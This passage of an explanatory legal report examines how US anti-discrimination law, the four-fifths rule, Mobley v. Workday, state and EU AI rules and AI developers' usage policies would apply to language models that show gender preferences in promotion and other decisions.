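Disparate treatment also requires intent, which is harder to apply to a language model. An employer may not know that its model reacts to names, and courts haven't settled whether the model's reaction counts as the employer's intent. An employer that ran a label-swap test, found a clear preference and kept using the system would probably have a weaker defence, which unfortunately gives cautious companies a reason not to test.

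Men have the same protection as women. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a heterosexual woman claimed that her employer had passed her over for a promotion and then demoted her in favour of gay colleagues. Because she belonged to a majority group, the lower court had required her to show extra "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. A man who lost a promotion because a model favoured women would therefore have to meet the same standard of proof as a woman who lost one because a model favoured men.

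To defend the preference as affirmative action, an employer would have to meet the conditions the Supreme Court set in *Weber* and *Johnson*. According to ASE's *What's New at the EEOC*, the employer typically has to identify a clear imbalance in a traditionally segregated job, adopt a temporary and narrowly tailored measure, and avoid unnecessary harm to other employees. A preference that a model happens to have doesn't meet the first two conditions, since nobody adopted it and it has no end date. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, rescinded its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action in the summer of 2026. As J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) points out, this doesn't reverse either Supreme Court decision.

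Outside employment, federal law also bans sex discrimination in mortgages and rentals, but the ban in education doesn't cover undergraduate admissions at private universities. A lender that used a model favouring women could therefore break federal law on sex discrimination, but an elite private college that used one for undergraduate admissions might not.

### Would the results fail the four-fifths rule?

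The best-known test for disparate impact comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. If one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate, the guidelines generally treat that as evidence of adverse impact. These are the ratios for Rozado's gender runs:

| Run | Men's rate / women's rate | Ratio |
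| --- | --- | --- |
| Favourable, field and name | 43.6 / 56.4 | 0.77 |
| Favourable, name only | 45.9 / 54.1 | 0.85 |
| Unfavourable, share who avoid the bad outcome | 48.7 / 51.3 | 0.95 |

Only the first ratio is below 0.8. In a choice between a man and a woman, the ratio falls below 0.8 when women are chosen more than about 55.6% of the time (1 / 1.8). The gender field was enough to move the result across that threshold.

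The rule is a poor fit for a forced choice between two people, because the ratio depends on the share of candidates an employer selects. In Rozado's test that share is always half, and the gap between women and men is 12.8 percentage points. With the same gap, an employer that advanced 90% of women and 77.2% of men would have a ratio of 0.86, which passes, while one that advanced 20% of women and 7.2% of men would have a ratio of 0.36. The ratio at Rozado's rates is 0.77, which would fall to about 0.46 (0.77³) over three rounds of promotion.

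The guidelines also apply only to an employer's selections among real applicants. The 56.4% figure combines promotions with decisions about op-eds, mortgages and donor organs, so the ratio for promotions alone could be above or below the guidelines' threshold.

More importantly, the four-fifths rule does not protect an employer from liability for disparate treatment. An employer that deliberately preferred women in one promotion would break the law even if its overall numbers were balanced. The ratio of 0.85 in the name-only run therefore wouldn't make that preference legal.

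### What has changed in federal policy?

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. The order can't repeal the disparate-impact provisions that Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991. Workers can still sue, but they can expect less help from the government.

The EEOC also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The same article reported the EEOC's view that the change wouldn't affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. The law firm Ogletree describes the agenda as a statement of intent that doesn't itself change the law. The guidelines were never as binding as a statute, because Title VII lets the EEOC issue binding regulations only on procedure, recordkeeping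 and reporting, according to the agency's regulatory plan. Without the guidelines, employers would lose a familiar benchmark, but a court could still find a disparate impact.

One of these changes conflicts with Rozado's advice to track outcomes by group. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex and race. Employers could still keep their own counts.

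None of this weakens the ban on disparate treatment. In December 2025, the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, publicly invited white men who had experienced discrimination at work to come forward. The agency could well be more interested in a hiring tool that measurably favors women than in one with an unexplained gap in outcomes.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading US case on AI in hiring concerns disparate impact. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and got none. Some rejections came within hours, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims go ahead.

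She also accepted that a software vendor might be liable. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that Workday could count as an "agent" of the employers because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional role of rejecting and advancing candidates. In March 2026, Lin ruled that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate-impact claims over age (HR Dive, 2026). Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite.

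The case is still far from a verdict. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and in September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the request in November, and the hearing is on 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the company's arguments. Workday says that its customers make the decisions, that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation. It also says that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. The court hasn't ruled on these arguments.

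The dispute shows how hard it is to prove bias from outcomes alone. Swapping labels in the software's inputs could test causation directly, at least for clues that can be swapped. One such clue is Morehouse College, a historically Black institution on Mobley's résumé, which the plaintiffs say could have revealed his race. The language models that Karvonen and Marks tested favoured Morehouse graduates, so a court couldn't assume from such experiments whether Workday's tools favour or disadvantage Black applicants. Workday's tools also do a different job from Rozado's models. One, for instance, compares a résumé with a job posting instead of choosing between two people.

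### State, city and European rules

Some states and cities, as well as the European Union, have rules for automated decisions that could cover choices like those Rozado tested:

| Law | Tested choices it could cover | Main duties | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | Promotion, layoff | No use of AI with a discriminatory effect; notice to workers | January 2026 |
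| New York City Local Law 144 | Promotion | Yearly independent bias audit, published summary, notice | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Mortgage, lease, university place, medical care, employment | Notice, explanation, human review | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Promotion, layoff, mortgage, university place, emergency triage, asylum | Risk management, data checks, record-keeping, human oversight | Originally August 2026 |

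The Illinois law matters most where federal enforcement has declined, because it covers discriminatory effects as well as intent. It could apply equally to a preference for women or for men.

New York's audit compares selection or scoring rates by sex, by race and by the two combined, so it could detect a disadvantage for Black men that Rozado's separate experiments would miss. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool with a ratio of 0.77 could pass if the employer published the figure. The law also applies only if the tool's output replaces or substantially assists the decision. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day. The state comptroller, however, found in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was ineffective.

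Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In May 2026, before that law took effect, the state replaced it with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which drops this duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The new law focuses on disclosure. A company must tell people that it uses automated technology in an important decision. If the outcome is bad for someone, the company has 30 days to explain the technology's role. The person can then ask for a human review, which the company must provide where commercially reasonable.

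Existing discrimination law still applies, and using AI is no defence. A similar rule on defences took effect in Connecticut in October 2026. In Colorado, the human reviewer must be trained, look at the underlying evidence and not simply accept the system's answer. The last condition may be hard to meet, because people in Wilson and colleagues' experiment closely followed biased recommendations.

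The person can also ask for the system's name and version number, which would help them run a label-swap test on their own file, unless the developer had already retired the model.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and enforcement may start slowly. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) says in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the attorney general's office plans to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber wants a binding grace period instead.

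The EU's rules cover more of Rozado's scenarios than any of the American rules do. They require human overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A company that puts a general-purpose model to a high-risk use can also take on the duties of the system's provider, which are much heavier than an ordinary user's. An employer that set up a chatbot to choose whom to promote could be in that position. These high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

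### What do the AI companies allow?

The developers' terms restrict such decisions too. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including employment, housing, credit, education, migration and law enforcement. Google's policy of December 2024 prohibits automated decisions made without human supervision if they materially harm people's rights, and gives employment, finance and housing as examples.

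Anthropic's policy of September 2025 requires a qualified person to review decisions on hiring, loans and housing before they become final, and requires disclosure that AI was involved. These requirements apply to consumer-facing uses, so they may not cover a manager who asks Claude to compare two employees. The policy bans some other uses, including decisions about criminal sentences, which are one of Rozado's unfavourable scenarios.

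All three policies would therefore allow a model to recommend one of two candidates for promotion if a person makes the final decision. None of them requires that person to form a view before seeing the recommendation.

This could matter in Colorado, where a new law exempts chatbots that nobody markets, configures or intends for important decisions, but only if the chatbot's usage policy prohibits using its output to make them. Policies that allow such use with human review don't seem to meet that condition. An employer whose manager asks ChatGPT which of two people to promote may therefore have to comply with the law, even if the company never meant to buy a decision-making tool. OpenAI would probably not share liability for a discriminatory choice, because the law holds developers responsible only for uses they intended, advertised or agreed to.
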